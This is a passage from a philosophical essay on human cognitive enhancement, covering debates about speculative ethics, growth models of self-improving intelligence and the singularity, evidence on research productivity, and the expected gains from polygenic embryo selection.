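Sparrow and Savulescu both assume that enhancements nobody has are worth arguing about. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) denies this in *If and Then*. He criticises arguments that begin with an "if" about some remote technology and move to a "then" that requires attention now, so that a mere possibility becomes something people must prepare for. For example, if scientists could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann thinks this legitimate hypothetical turns too easily into the claim that anyone who doubts such research is already complicit in murder. Another of his examples is about abundance: if molecular manufacturing could arrive within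 20 to 50 years, we must prepare for a new kind of economy.

He objects that this pattern makes remote possibilities seem likely without evidence, and that it wastes ethical concern, which he considers scarce. He writes that while ethicists discussed machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already treating tremor and depression with electrodes deep in the brain, with disturbing effects on patients' moods and movements. He also argues that we cannot really imagine ourselves as something other than we are, so people who discuss enhancement end up treating a human being as a collection of separate functions to improve one at a time.

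Nordmann criticises opponents of enhancement as much as its promoters. Bostrom and Ord had suggested that much opposition to enhancement might come from an irrational preference for the way things are. They argued that anyone who objects to both raising and lowering intelligence needs a reason for thinking the present level is best. Nordmann replies that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. Those who warned about global warming had to produce evidence that it was real, whereas sceptics of enhancement have to justify their refusal to prepare for something nobody has shown to be coming. He thinks that critics who accept this burden and write long arguments against future enhancements make those enhancements more credible.

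The exchange about obsolescence fits his description well. Savulescu accuses Sparrow of the same bias. He points out that life expectancy was about 50 a century ago and that nobody now regrets the increase to 80. Sparrow argues at length against enhancements that he doubts anyone will be able to provide.

Nordmann's criticism goes too far if it means that ethicists should discuss only what is likely, because how bad an outcome would be matters as well as how probable it is. If one harm is certain and another has a 1% chance of happening but would be a thousand times worse, the unlikely harm is ten times as bad in expectation. Ethicists who waited until a technology was close would also have nothing to say while scientists were deciding whether to develop it, which may be when advice is most useful. However, this defence can be abused, because anyone can imagine a harm large enough to make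 up for a tiny probability, unless there is some evidence about what that probability is.

Nordmann does allow thought experiments about enhancement as a way of thinking about human nature, provided that nobody presents them as foresight. Oxford Martin School's *Speculating about technology in ethics* draws a similar distinction. Savulescu and Persson's "God Machine" is plainly a device for analysing freedom of action, but in some debates about cognitive enhancement it is less clear whether ethicists are making a conceptual point or recommending a policy. The philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald also accepts speculation about future technologies, as long as those who speculate clarify what kind of knowledge they are relying on, but he would call this exploratory philosophy and not applied ethics.

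Sparrow's rat race is a thought experiment about what would follow from continuing progress, but he also recommends that designers of neural implants make them safe to remove and replace, and says that governments could refuse to fund research into particular enhancements. The advice about implants makes sense even if progress is slow, because any manufacturer can go out of business. A refusal to fund research would need much more support, since it would give up benefits to avoid a harm that arises only if progress is rapid.

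In *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics*, Racine, Martin and colleagues (2014) try to improve speculation rather than end it. They examined the debate about healthy people who take stimulants to think better. These drugs already exist, so the speculation concerned how well and how safely they work, how many people take them, and whether their use would become normal. They recommend that ethicists state their assumptions and how much weight they give each one, check those assumptions against research in other disciplines, and take a broader view of the subject.

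Sparrow meets the first of these standards better than most. He says what he assumes about the pace of progress and which assumptions would undermine his argument. He checks his assumptions less well, because he bases his estimate of the pace on consumer electronics and not on the history of drugs, implants or genetics. Johnson and Romanis, who defend speculation, also warn against assuming that a technology is inevitable, an assumption they find in arguments both for and against new technologies. Sparrow avoids this mistake. He points out that societies have often failed to develop technologies they had the science to invent, and that governments already influence research through funding and law.

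Many bioethicists seem not to check their assumptions against science very often. Żuradzki and colleagues examined 1,360 bioethics papers on enhancement and related subjects, published between 1971 and 2021. These papers made almost 11,000 references to journal articles, about half of them in science and medicine journals. In a random sample of 100 articles cited from those journals, 41 contained no empirical research, and bioethicists had used only 20 as evidence for a specific claim about bioscience. Żuradzki and colleagues name moral enhancement and Sparrow's work on obsolescence among the discussions of technology that does not yet exist.

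Their evidence has limits. The collection includes papers on conservation and on bringing back extinct species. A philosopher can make a good argument about competition without citing any biology, but biology matters a great deal when writers disagree about whether a technology is feasible, as Savulescu and Sparrow do.

### Using the same assumptions for benefits and harms

Sparrow's complaint about the singularity and Savulescu's complaint about Sparrow both rest on the principle that people should judge the benefits and harms of enhancement under the same technological assumptions. They would first agree which technologies exist in the scenario and how fast they improve. Anyone could then use those technologies to argue for a benefit, a harm or a rescue from harm. Anyone who added another technology would have to let everyone else use it too, and reconsider both the harms and the benefits.

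A new power can remove one harm and create another. Suppose that an advocate adds a way of editing genes in adult brains, so that the woman born in 2040 can have the latest memory enhancement at 30. She is no longer obsolete because of when she was born, but if the treatment is expensive, the richest people her age can have it every year, and she may fall behind them. An advocate who mentioned only the harm that was removed would be misleading people.

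Johnson and Romanis follow the principle when they imagine that scientists could enhance traits that depend on many genes, and apply this assumption to both intelligence and altruism. They suggest we might then conclude that altruism would have to become widespread before anyone allowed the enhancement of intelligence. Sparrow, by contrast, makes one of the two traits harder to enhance without giving a reason. Their example also raises the question of which enhancement comes first, which Sparrow and Savulescu both neglect. If moral enhancement arrived 30 years after cognitive enhancement, it would be too late to help the first obsolete cohorts through most of their careers.

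A scenario can apply the same assumptions to powers and harms and still treat some technologies as more feasible than others. Nordmann distinguishes between what the laws of nature permit and what people can build. If all we know about a rescue and a harm is that both are physically possible, the rescue should count for no more than the harm. If there is good evidence that one enhancement is much harder than another, a scenario can include only the easier one, but whoever proposes it should present that evidence.

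Advocates and critics could both accept this rule, because neither has to concede anything about which technologies will arrive. For the same reason, the rule cannot show that a singularity will not happen. It governs comparisons within a scenario and says nothing about how likely the scenario is. An insurer who cannot estimate the damage from a flood may leave floods out of a policy, but the chance of a flood stays the same. In the same way, the difficulty of discussing harms after a singularity is a reason to discuss them separately, and it is no evidence against a singularity. (Forecasts about AI raise the same problem; see "What carries over to forecasts of an AI intelligence explosion".)

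Sparrow presents the absence of a singularity as an assumption, which limits what he can conclude. Suppose that someone gives a 20% chance to a singularity, 40% to progress that is slow or soon ends, and 40% to rapid and continuing progress. Sparrow's argument would apply only to the last 40%. Before deciding whether to restrict an enhancement, that person would also need to consider the other 60%, including a singularity that might make obsolescence either trivial or much worse. These percentages are invented, and better ones would require evidence about how much faster enhanced people could improve enhancement.

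## When greater intelligence speeds up its own growth

Whether enhancement leads to runaway growth in intelligence depends on how much each gain speeds up the next. A simple growth model gives the exact condition, but it is much harder to find out whether real enhancements would meet it.

### A model of self-improving intelligence

Let *I* be the intelligence of the people who develop enhancements, and suppose that they use each improvement themselves as soon as they have made it. Their intelligence might then grow according to the equation

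d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*k*

The left-hand side is how much intelligence rises per year. The constant *c* sets the pace at the start, and the exponent *k* represents the returns to intelligence. If *k* is 0, more intelligent people make no faster progress than anyone else. If *k* is 1, people who are twice as intelligent gain twice as many units of intelligence a year, and if *k* is 2, they gain four times as many.

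The model has a finite-time singularity whenever *k* is greater than 1. Dividing both sides by *I* gives a percentage growth rate of *cI*^(*k* − 1). When *k* is above 1, this rate rises as intelligence rises. When *k* is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When *k* is below 1, intelligence keeps increasing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Suppose *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.02 a year, so growth begins at 2% a year for any *k*.

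| Year | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 75 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 90 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.39 | no finite value |

The formulas for the three columns are (1 + 0.01*t*)², e^(0.02*t*) and 1/(1 − 0.01*t*)². For the first 25 years, the columns are so close that they would be hard to tell apart if intelligence were measured with an error of 10%. By year 75, the third column is five times the first.

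The singularity can be far off even if *k* is above 1. With these starting values it arrives in year 50/(*k* − 1), so if *k* were 1.1 it would come in year 500, and intelligence after a century would be only 9.3. Growth can also be fast when *k* is below 1. If *k* were 0.9 but growth began at 20% a year, intelligence would rise about 59,000-fold in a century.

Economists use the same equation for the growth of knowledge, and some reject values of *k* above 1 because nobody could acquire infinite knowledge in finite time. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, replies that a model doesn't have to hold forever to be useful. It might describe growth well for decades, until a factor it leaves out becomes dominant. In the last column, intelligence has grown a hundredfold by year 90, so a model that failed in year 95 would still have predicted that increase.

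Growth can also be faster than exponential without a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord gives the example of growth proportional to *I* log *I*. If the constant of proportionality is 0.02 per year and intelligence starts at 2.72, it would reach about 1,600 after one century and more than 10²³ after two, but it would be finite at every date.

The computer scientist Edward Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, says he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. In his next post for Princeton CITP, a research centre for technology policy, he suggests that growth might be far slower than exponential. He considers a machine whose intelligence grows in proportion to log *I*. When such a machine's intelligence has gone from 10 to 100, it gains only twice as many units a year as before, so its percentage growth rate has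 fallen to a fifth. Over a long time *T*, its intelligence grows roughly like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. (The starting value must be above 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a machine that started there would never improve.)

Felten takes this case seriously because of computer chess. The computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially for more than 30 years, and their algorithms improved at a similar rate. Yet their Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, rose in nearly a straight line. If designing better minds is like playing better chess, a large increase in the designer's intelligence will produce only a small improvement in the designs. Felten finds it very plausible that the two are alike, though he does not claim to know it.

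### What the model leaves out

Chess also shows how much the result depends on the unit. A player rated 100 Elo points above another should win 64% of the time, or odds of 16 to 9. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again, so a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. So when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating an opponent who doesn't improve rise exponentially. Felten calls the rating the natural measure of skill, but if skill is measured by odds instead, exponential inputs have produced exponential results.

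Intelligence has no natural unit either. An IQ score is a person's standing relative to a population, with 15 points for each standard deviation, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the choice of measure among the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections, because growth that looks exponential on one measure may look linear on another, such as a logarithmic scale. Chalmers concedes that if his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one. He therefore restricts it to measures that agree reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

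A finite-time singularity remains on any scale of intelligence that has no upper limit, including a logarithmic one. But how fast intelligence grows over a finite period, which is what matters in practice, does depend on the scale.

One solution is to measure intelligence by its results, for example by how many ordinary researchers it would take to match one enhanced researcher. Chalmers similarly argues that an explosion doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires an ability that helps those who have it create others with more of it, and a link between that ability and the abilities people care about. For human enhancement, the self-increasing ability would be skill at developing enhancements. This skill might grow enormously without making anyone wiser or happier, so the link needs separate evidence.

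In the model, intelligence is also the only limit on research. Thorstad points out that if a tenth of the steps in an algorithm cannot be made faster, the algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Research on enhancement is likely to have slow steps too, since a trial of a drug's effects over five years takes five years, however clever the researchers are. If such steps limited researchers to ten times their original speed, growth that began at 2% a year could never exceed 20%. That would still be very fast, but exponential at most.

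Leaving out other inputs can also make a runaway look less likely than it is. Sandberg describes a model in which research draws on both past discoveries and capital, such as laboratories and machines. Discoveries and capital each make the other grow, and together they can produce a finite-time singularity even if the population stays the same and neither could produce one alone.

Finally, *k* might change as intelligence rises. Sandberg considers a universe with a limited number of useful facts, where knowledge would grow exponentially at first and then level off. The model also assumes that every gain takes effect immediately, but Ord shows that a finite-time singularity requires the time between improvements to shrink towards zero (see "Genetic enhancement: delays, gains and limits").

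### Chalmers's argument

Like Good, Chalmers expects a sequence of machines, each designing a better successor. His 2010 argument depends on his "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Suppose that one generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. If the thesis is true, the gains never shrink, and intelligence grows a hundredfold within 49 generations. Chalmers contrasts this with diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

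The thesis does not specify how long a generation lasts. If every generation takes the same time, constant percentage gains produce exponential growth, which corresponds to *k* = 1. Forty-nine generations of 25 years would take more than 1,200 years. Chalmers gets a finite-time singularity by adding an explosion of speed. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer and works twice as fast, each generation takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Enhanced people could not easily do the same because, as Chalmers notes, biological brains probably have a speed limit.

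He also requires the method to be extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible, since, as he notes, better sex does not produce genius babies. Copying a brain into a computer would have the same problem, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent than the original.

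Some kinds of human enhancement meet this requirement better than others. Embryo selection improves as genetic predictions improve, but it is limited to the embryos the parents can produce. Gene editing is more promising in principle, because geneticists who knew which changes raised intelligence could keep adding them. Drugs are harder to extend, because increasing the dose of a drug that improves attention does not keep improving it, and the next drug may require an unrelated discovery. People can extend education by adding years of study, but each year leaves less time for research.

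Implants and external tools are the enhancements most clearly open to further improvement, since engineers know how to make better electronics and software. But a better device must also improve the user's thinking. A device with a thousand times as much memory may be hardly more useful to a person who can attend to only a few things at once.

A runaway requires a method that people can keep extending and that also makes them better at extending it. Opticians can keep making better glasses, but people who see better do not invent glasses much faster.

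Chalmers believes that enhanced brains could begin an intelligence explosion, because people with them might find further enhancements that nobody can find now. But he suspects that enhancement that keeps the brain's biological core would be at best a first stage, before people replace the core or design wholly new systems. The philosopher David Pearce (2012) is more optimistic about biology. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he predicts that humans, whom he calls "recursively self-improving organic robots", will rewrite their own genetic code until they become superintelligent.

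### Is the proportionality thesis true?

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle to intelligence amplifying itself, though he thinks people are more likely to stop an intelligence explosion by choice. His main reason for expecting returns not to diminish is a comparison between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. When a journal published 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none focused on this thesis.

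Thorstad later objected that the example covers only one moment in the history of computing, whereas the thesis concerns the whole course of improvement. That moment also came early, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high in Turing's day and still deny that they would stay high through dozens of rounds of improvement.

The table above supports him. Its three columns are nearly the same for 25 years, so someone who observed only those years could not tell which would reach infinity. If a drug made researchers 10% more productive, and they used it to develop a second drug with a larger effect, that would be impressive evidence about the early stages, but it would not show what the tenth drug would do. Likewise, a disappointing first drug would not rule out a runaway later. But a runaway requires returns to remain high at every stage until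 intelligence is far above its present level, so one lasting fall before then would be enough to prove sceptics right.

Chalmers had reduced this burden somewhat by requiring the thesis to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. This addresses the objection that nothing grows forever, but Thorstad's objection remains, since even 49 generations are many more than one example can support.

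Thorstad also complains that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes Walsh's related point that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at that task. The difference may be large for human enhancement, since a brilliant mathematician has no special knowledge of how to make a child better at mathematics.

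In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author reply to recent philosophical critics by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for AI safety. They also defend strong growth assumptions, using evidence about machine learning and a new mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but maintains that self-improvement could change AI systems' abilities significantly in a short time.

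Neither reply does much for human enhancement. Evidence about machine learning concerns software, which engineers can copy and change within hours. Sandberg's survey finds that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if people can copy "mental capital", as they could with an AI or a brain emulation. Nobody can copy an enhanced researcher. ("What carries over to forecasts of an AI intelligence explosion" considers estimates of the returns in AI research.)

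### Chiang's argument about individuals and civilisations

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2021) makes the objection about design ability more concrete in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. He argues that a person with an IQ of 300 would not necessarily know how to produce a person with an IQ of 350. Such a person might at best be able to raise everyone else to 200, which would be an astonishing achievement but would not lead to further rounds of enhancement or an intelligence explosion.

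He adds that people with IQs of 130 or 160 have not learned how to raise someone's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier. This is slightly too strong, because doctors prevent severe intellectual disability in babies with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, by giving them a special diet. But the diet corrects one known fault and does nothing for people who don't have that fault, so the method is not extendible in Chalmers's terms.

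An IQ of 300 has no clear meaning, because it would be more than 13 standard deviations above average, far beyond anyone on whom a test could be based. Chiang's argument does not depend on the number. He shows that being more intelligent than everyone else does not entail knowing how to make someone more intelligent still. This is a sound reason to question Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion. But Chiang has not shown that the person with an IQ of 300 would fail to make someone more intelligent. In the growth model, his example is a case in which returns collapse after one round, and other cases remain possible.

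Chiang does believe in one kind of self-improvement, that of civilisation as a whole. People ten thousand years ago were probably as intelligent as people today, but we have the benefit of everything people have invented since, including inventions that help us think. Written numerals, for instance, make arithmetic easier, and people who can do arithmetic can invent more things. No single person has to understand the whole process.

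This part of his argument leaves open the possibility of runaway growth in civilisations rather than individuals. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people improve technology faster, and better technology supports more people. The population then grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, which leads to a finite-time singularity even though no individual becomes more intelligent. The real population stopped following this pattern in the twentieth century, but the model shows that a civilisation can have the kind of feedback that leads to a singularity.

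It also weakens his point about IQ. If civilisations make progress collectively, nobody with an IQ of 300 would need to know how to produce someone with an IQ of 350. Thousands of enhanced geneticists, chemists and engineers could each contribute part of the answer, as specialists already do with modern computer chips, which no single engineer knows how to make from raw materials.

However, a runaway through enhancement would be slower at the level of a civilisation. One enhanced genius would hardly affect the pace of research. If an enhancement made 1% of researchers each worth two ordinary ones, total research effort would rise by only 1%. The enhancement would have to spread widely among researchers before it noticeably sped up the development of the next one, and the slow steps in research would remain. A civilisation can also get the same increase in effort by training more researchers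 or giving them better equipment, so enhancement would be one source of growth among several, and perhaps not the most important.

### Evidence about invention and research

The returns to intelligence depend on how much more research people get done when they are more intelligent, and on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Researchers have studied these two quantities separately. Suppose a researcher's output rises as *I*^*p*, and the effort needed for another 1% gain rises as *I*^*b*. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to *I*^(*p* − *b*), so *k* = 1 + *p* − *b*, and there is a runaway if *p* is greater than *b*. (Ord gives a similar formula for AI research.) If *p* were 1 and *b* were 0.5, *k* would be 1.5, as in the last column of the table. If *p* were 0.5 and *b* were 1, *k* would be 0.5.

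Studies of ability and invention are relevant to *p*. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) combined Finnish records of income, patents and IQ. It found that people with higher IQs were more likely to become inventors, only partly because they received more education. The relationship remained among brothers close in age, which makes family background a less likely explanation.

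Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked American patent records to tax records in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* Children's early mathematics scores strongly predicted whether they would become inventors, but so did their parents' incomes. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes, and large gaps by family income remained among children with similar scores. Many able people evidently never become inventors, so a society could probably raise its rate of invention substantially without making anyone more intelligent.

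These studies make it reasonable to think that *p* is above zero, but they don't establish its value. They show who becomes an inventor when people differ in ability. If research jobs are limited and go to the most able applicants, raising everyone's ability equally would not create more inventors, although those who got the jobs might invent more. Patent counts are also a poor measure of how difficult or valuable the inventions were. And the studies cover only the present range of human ability, so using them to predict what people far outside that range could do would repeat the mistake that Thorstad finds in Chalmers.

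The best-known evidence on *b* comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which divides the rate of progress in several fields by the amount of research behind it. Thorstad reports that this measure of research productivity fell 18-fold in semiconductors between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies made up for the fall by increasing their research effort by about 7% a year. Across the American economy, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halved roughly every 13 years.

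Thorstad gives two more examples from other studies. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15%. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet applies the point to science in general. He estimates that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew tenfold in 50 years. He concludes that a self-improving AI would stagnate unless its resources also grew exponentially.

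This evidence counts against a runaway, because it suggests that *b* is usually above zero. But a runaway is still possible if *p* is larger than *b*. Bloom and colleagues measured the amount of research, and researchers' intelligence had not risen by 2014 along with the number of transistors on a chip. We therefore can't tell from the fall in productivity what would have happened if it had. The drug figures are also hard to apply to enhancement, because the cost of a new drug includes the trials that regulators demand, and most of the drugs treat diseases.

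The semiconductor figures come closest to measuring *k* directly, at least for external tools. Chip designers use computers, so each generation of chips helped people design the next, yet research productivity still fell 18-fold. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three-million-fold. An 18-fold fall in productivity over that range means that the percentage growth rate, under constant research effort, would have fallen roughly in inverse proportion to the 0.2 power of the number of transistors. That corresponds to a *k* of about 0.8, just short of exponential growth.

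But this *k* is for transistors per chip. If people's ability to do research rises much more slowly than the number of transistors in their computers, as Felten's chess example suggests it might, *k* for that ability could be much lower. The figures also don't apply to genes or drugs, which people cannot use to design better genes or drugs the way engineers use chips to design better chips. To measure *k* for those, someone would have to follow several rounds of enhancement and record how much each one improved the work of the people who developed the next.

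## Genetic enhancement: delays, gains and limits

Enhanced embryos take about 25 years to become researchers, so genetic enhancement cannot produce a finite-time singularity, however large its gains. It could still cause a break in history if each round added enough intelligence, so the size of the gains matters as much as the delay.

### Three delays

A round of genetic enhancement includes three delays: making the embryo, learning whether the change worked, and waiting for the enhanced person to do research.

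A couple can choose among embryos from one course of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) within a few weeks. But breeders get large changes by selecting over many generations, and ten human generations normally take about 250 years.

Learning whether the change worked can take much longer, depending on the method. Embryo selection uses combinations of genes that the parents might have produced anyway, so researchers can test their predictions on adults who are alive today. The geneticist Shai Carmi says in *Questions and answers on our paper* that his group relied on existing data and simulations because they could not experiment on embryos or wait years for the results. Gene editing could create combinations that nobody has had before, so researchers would face the full wait for adult results that Sparrow and Schaefer describe.

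Cattle breeders have already shortened this wait. They can estimate a bull's genetic value from his DNA at birth, and they breed from the young males with the highest scores. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) reports that geneticists attribute most of the method's recent success to shorter generations. However, breeders don't need the cattle to do the research, whereas enhanced people would have to grow up and become scientists before they could help design the next generation.

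With people, that wait is unavoidable. It runs at the same time as the wait for a new researcher, because the same child has to grow up for both. By the earlier estimate of 25 years from conception to trained researcher, a round therefore takes about 25 years plus the time needed to make the embryo. That estimate may be too long for very gifted children, but even if they could start at 15, only six rounds would fit in a century.

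### Why a finite-time singularity needs shrinking rounds

Suppose that each round of enhancement takes at least *d* years and multiplies people's ability to develop enhancements by a finite factor. At most *t*/*d* rounds can be completed by year *t*, so ability in that year is its starting value multiplied by a finite number of finite factors. Ability is therefore finite in every year.

If *d* is 25, a century contains four rounds. Ability rises by 46% over the century if each round raises it by 10%, and 16-fold if each round doubles it. If the gains themselves grow, from twofold to fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, ability rises 1,024-fold. This growth is faster than exponential, but ability is still finite at every date.

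A finite-time singularity can occur only if ability grows without limit as the rounds accumulate and the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total. Shorter and shorter rounds don't guarantee a finite total. If they lasted 25 years, then 25/2, 25/3, 25/4 and so on, their length would shrink towards zero, but the total would eventually exceed any number of years. Thirty rounds would be completed in the first century, but there would be no date by which infinitely many had taken place. If each round instead took half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's explosion of speed, the total would be 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years.

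| Rounds completed | Every round takes 25 years | Each round takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 25 | Year 25 |
| 2 | Year 50 | Year 37.5 |
| 3 | Year 75 | Year 43.8 |
| 4 | Year 100 | Year 46.9 |
| 10 | Year 250 | Year 49.95 |
| Infinitely many | Never | Year 50 |

Humans could not keep to the schedule in the last column. The seventh round would take less than five months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. In the tenth round, a child would have to be conceived, grow up and improve on the previous design in about 18 days.

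Progress would still be finite if geneticists started new rounds before earlier ones ended, perhaps releasing a new version every five years, as Sparrow supposes. Progress in the first 25 years depends on people conceived before the period began, and a finite number of people with finite abilities can make only finite progress. Their work determines how capable the people conceived in those years can be, and those people affect progress over the next 25 years. Progress might accelerate from one period to the next, but it would be finite in each of them.

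This proof rules out only one of the four meanings of "singularity". Technological change could still keep accelerating, and Vinge's limit on foresight could still hold. Good's sequence of minds designing better minds could still occur, though too slowly for "explosion" to describe it well. The proof also assumes that every improvement requires a child to grow up, which would no longer be true if enhanced people built Good's machine.

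### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only kind of genetic enhancement for intelligence that anyone now sells. It has four steps:

1. Doctors collect eggs from a woman and fertilise them. A typical IVF cycle produces about five viable embryos.
2. Technicians take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA at many points.
3. They calculate a polygenic score for each embryo by counting the variants that earlier studies linked to the trait and giving more weight to those with stronger links.
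4. Doctors implant the embryo with the highest score. If it does not lead to a birth, they try the next.

The average gain over choosing an embryo at random is

gain = *σ* × *r* × *m*ₙ / √2

Here *σ* is the trait's standard deviation in the population, which is 15 points for IQ, and *r* is the correlation between the score and the trait. *m*ₙ is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations above the mean. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The √2 appears because siblings' scores have half the variance of scores in the whole population. Karavani and colleagues approximate the gain as 0.77*σr*√(ln *n*), which shows more clearly how slowly the gain rises with the number of embryos.

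The table gives the expected gain in IQ points for three scores: one that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ in 2019, one that the screening company Herasight described in 2026, and a hypothetical one that explains half of the variation.

| Embryos | 2019 score (*r* = 0.21) | Herasight's score (*r* = 0.45) | Hypothetical score (*r* = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
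| 10 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

The last column matches the best-known early estimate. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, put the average gain from selecting the best of ten embryos at 11.5 points. They assumed that geneticists could eventually predict the whole genetic contribution to intelligence. Even so, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

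Karavani and colleagues tested embryo selection using the scores available in 2019. They used genetic data from 102 Ashkenazi Jewish couples and 919 young Greek men to simulate the embryos that real or randomly matched couples might have produced. Selecting from five embryos gave an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres if the parents selected for height. With ten embryos, the gain was about three points or three centimetres. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of 11.5 points is higher almost entirely because it assumed a more accurate score.

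They also examined 28 real families with an average of nearly ten adult children each, treating the children as if they had been embryos available for selection. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven families. In five, that child was shorter than the sibling average. Scores for height were much more accurate than scores for IQ, so selecting for IQ in the same way would probably have given worse results.

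Better scores would not remove this uncertainty. Karavani and colleagues imagine a couple of average intelligence who choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. Even if the score and the parents' IQs together captured the entire genetic contribution, the child's IQ could plausibly be anywhere from 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of being below average. This uncertainty matters a great deal to the parents, but it has less effect on the pace of research, which depends on averages over many people.

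The practical gains are smaller than the table suggests. Some embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes, some do not survive freezing, and others fail to implant or end in miscarriage. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. Using the best score of 2016, he estimated a gain of 0.4 to 0.7 IQ points. Parents who select for several traits also gain less on each. Giving equal weight to four unrelated traits would produce half the IQ gain of selecting for IQ alone.

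### Claims from screening companies

Companies now sell such predictions to parents. According to the American public radio station WAER (2026), Orchid Health calculates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, body mass index, longevity and IQ. A third company, Nucleus, offers to test up to 20 embryos for hundreds of traits. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* compares this to Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and objects that intelligence has no major genetic markers. That is true, but a polygenic score can still make a useful prediction by adding up many tiny effects. Its usefulness for choosing between embryos depends on how well it distinguishes between siblings.

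Herasight tested this in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), using 4,642 pairs of siblings from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Within families, the company's score had a correlation of 0.36 with results on a short reasoning test. People often get different results when they retake such a short test, which makes any prediction look less accurate than it is. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.46 with underlying ability. A second sample of 736 pairs of American siblings gave 0.41, and the combined estimate was 0.45, the figure in the table.

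Herasight did not reveal how the score was built, so outsiders cannot check it. All three of the journal's reviewers initially asked for the details, and one strongly recommended rejecting the paper without them. The editor published the paper but acknowledged that nobody could independently verify how much the score predicts.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev is much more sceptical. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he uses a large study of siblings to estimate an upper limit on what any score of this type could achieve. Even a perfect score would explain about 14% of the variation in IQ, and selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 points. He points out that a person's IQ typically changes by 8 points between two tests taken a month apart. This comparison understates the gain's importance, because random changes between tests cancel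 out over a large group, whereas a real gain of 6 points would raise the group's average by 6.

The two estimates are closer than they seem. Without the correction for unreliable tests, Herasight's result implies a gain of 5.8 points from ten embryos, just below Gusev's limit. If the tests in the sibling study behind that limit were also unreliable, the limit is too low. Either way, a gain of 6 or 7 points is possible only in favourable conditions, since few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from.

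Such a gain could still matter to research. If everyone's IQ rose by 7 points, about four times as many people would score above 145. But Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF. If only a tenth of people gained 7 points, the number above 145 would rise by about a third. Those people could contribute to research only after they had grown up ("What carries over to forecasts of an AI intelligence explosion" covers whether that would be too late to matter).

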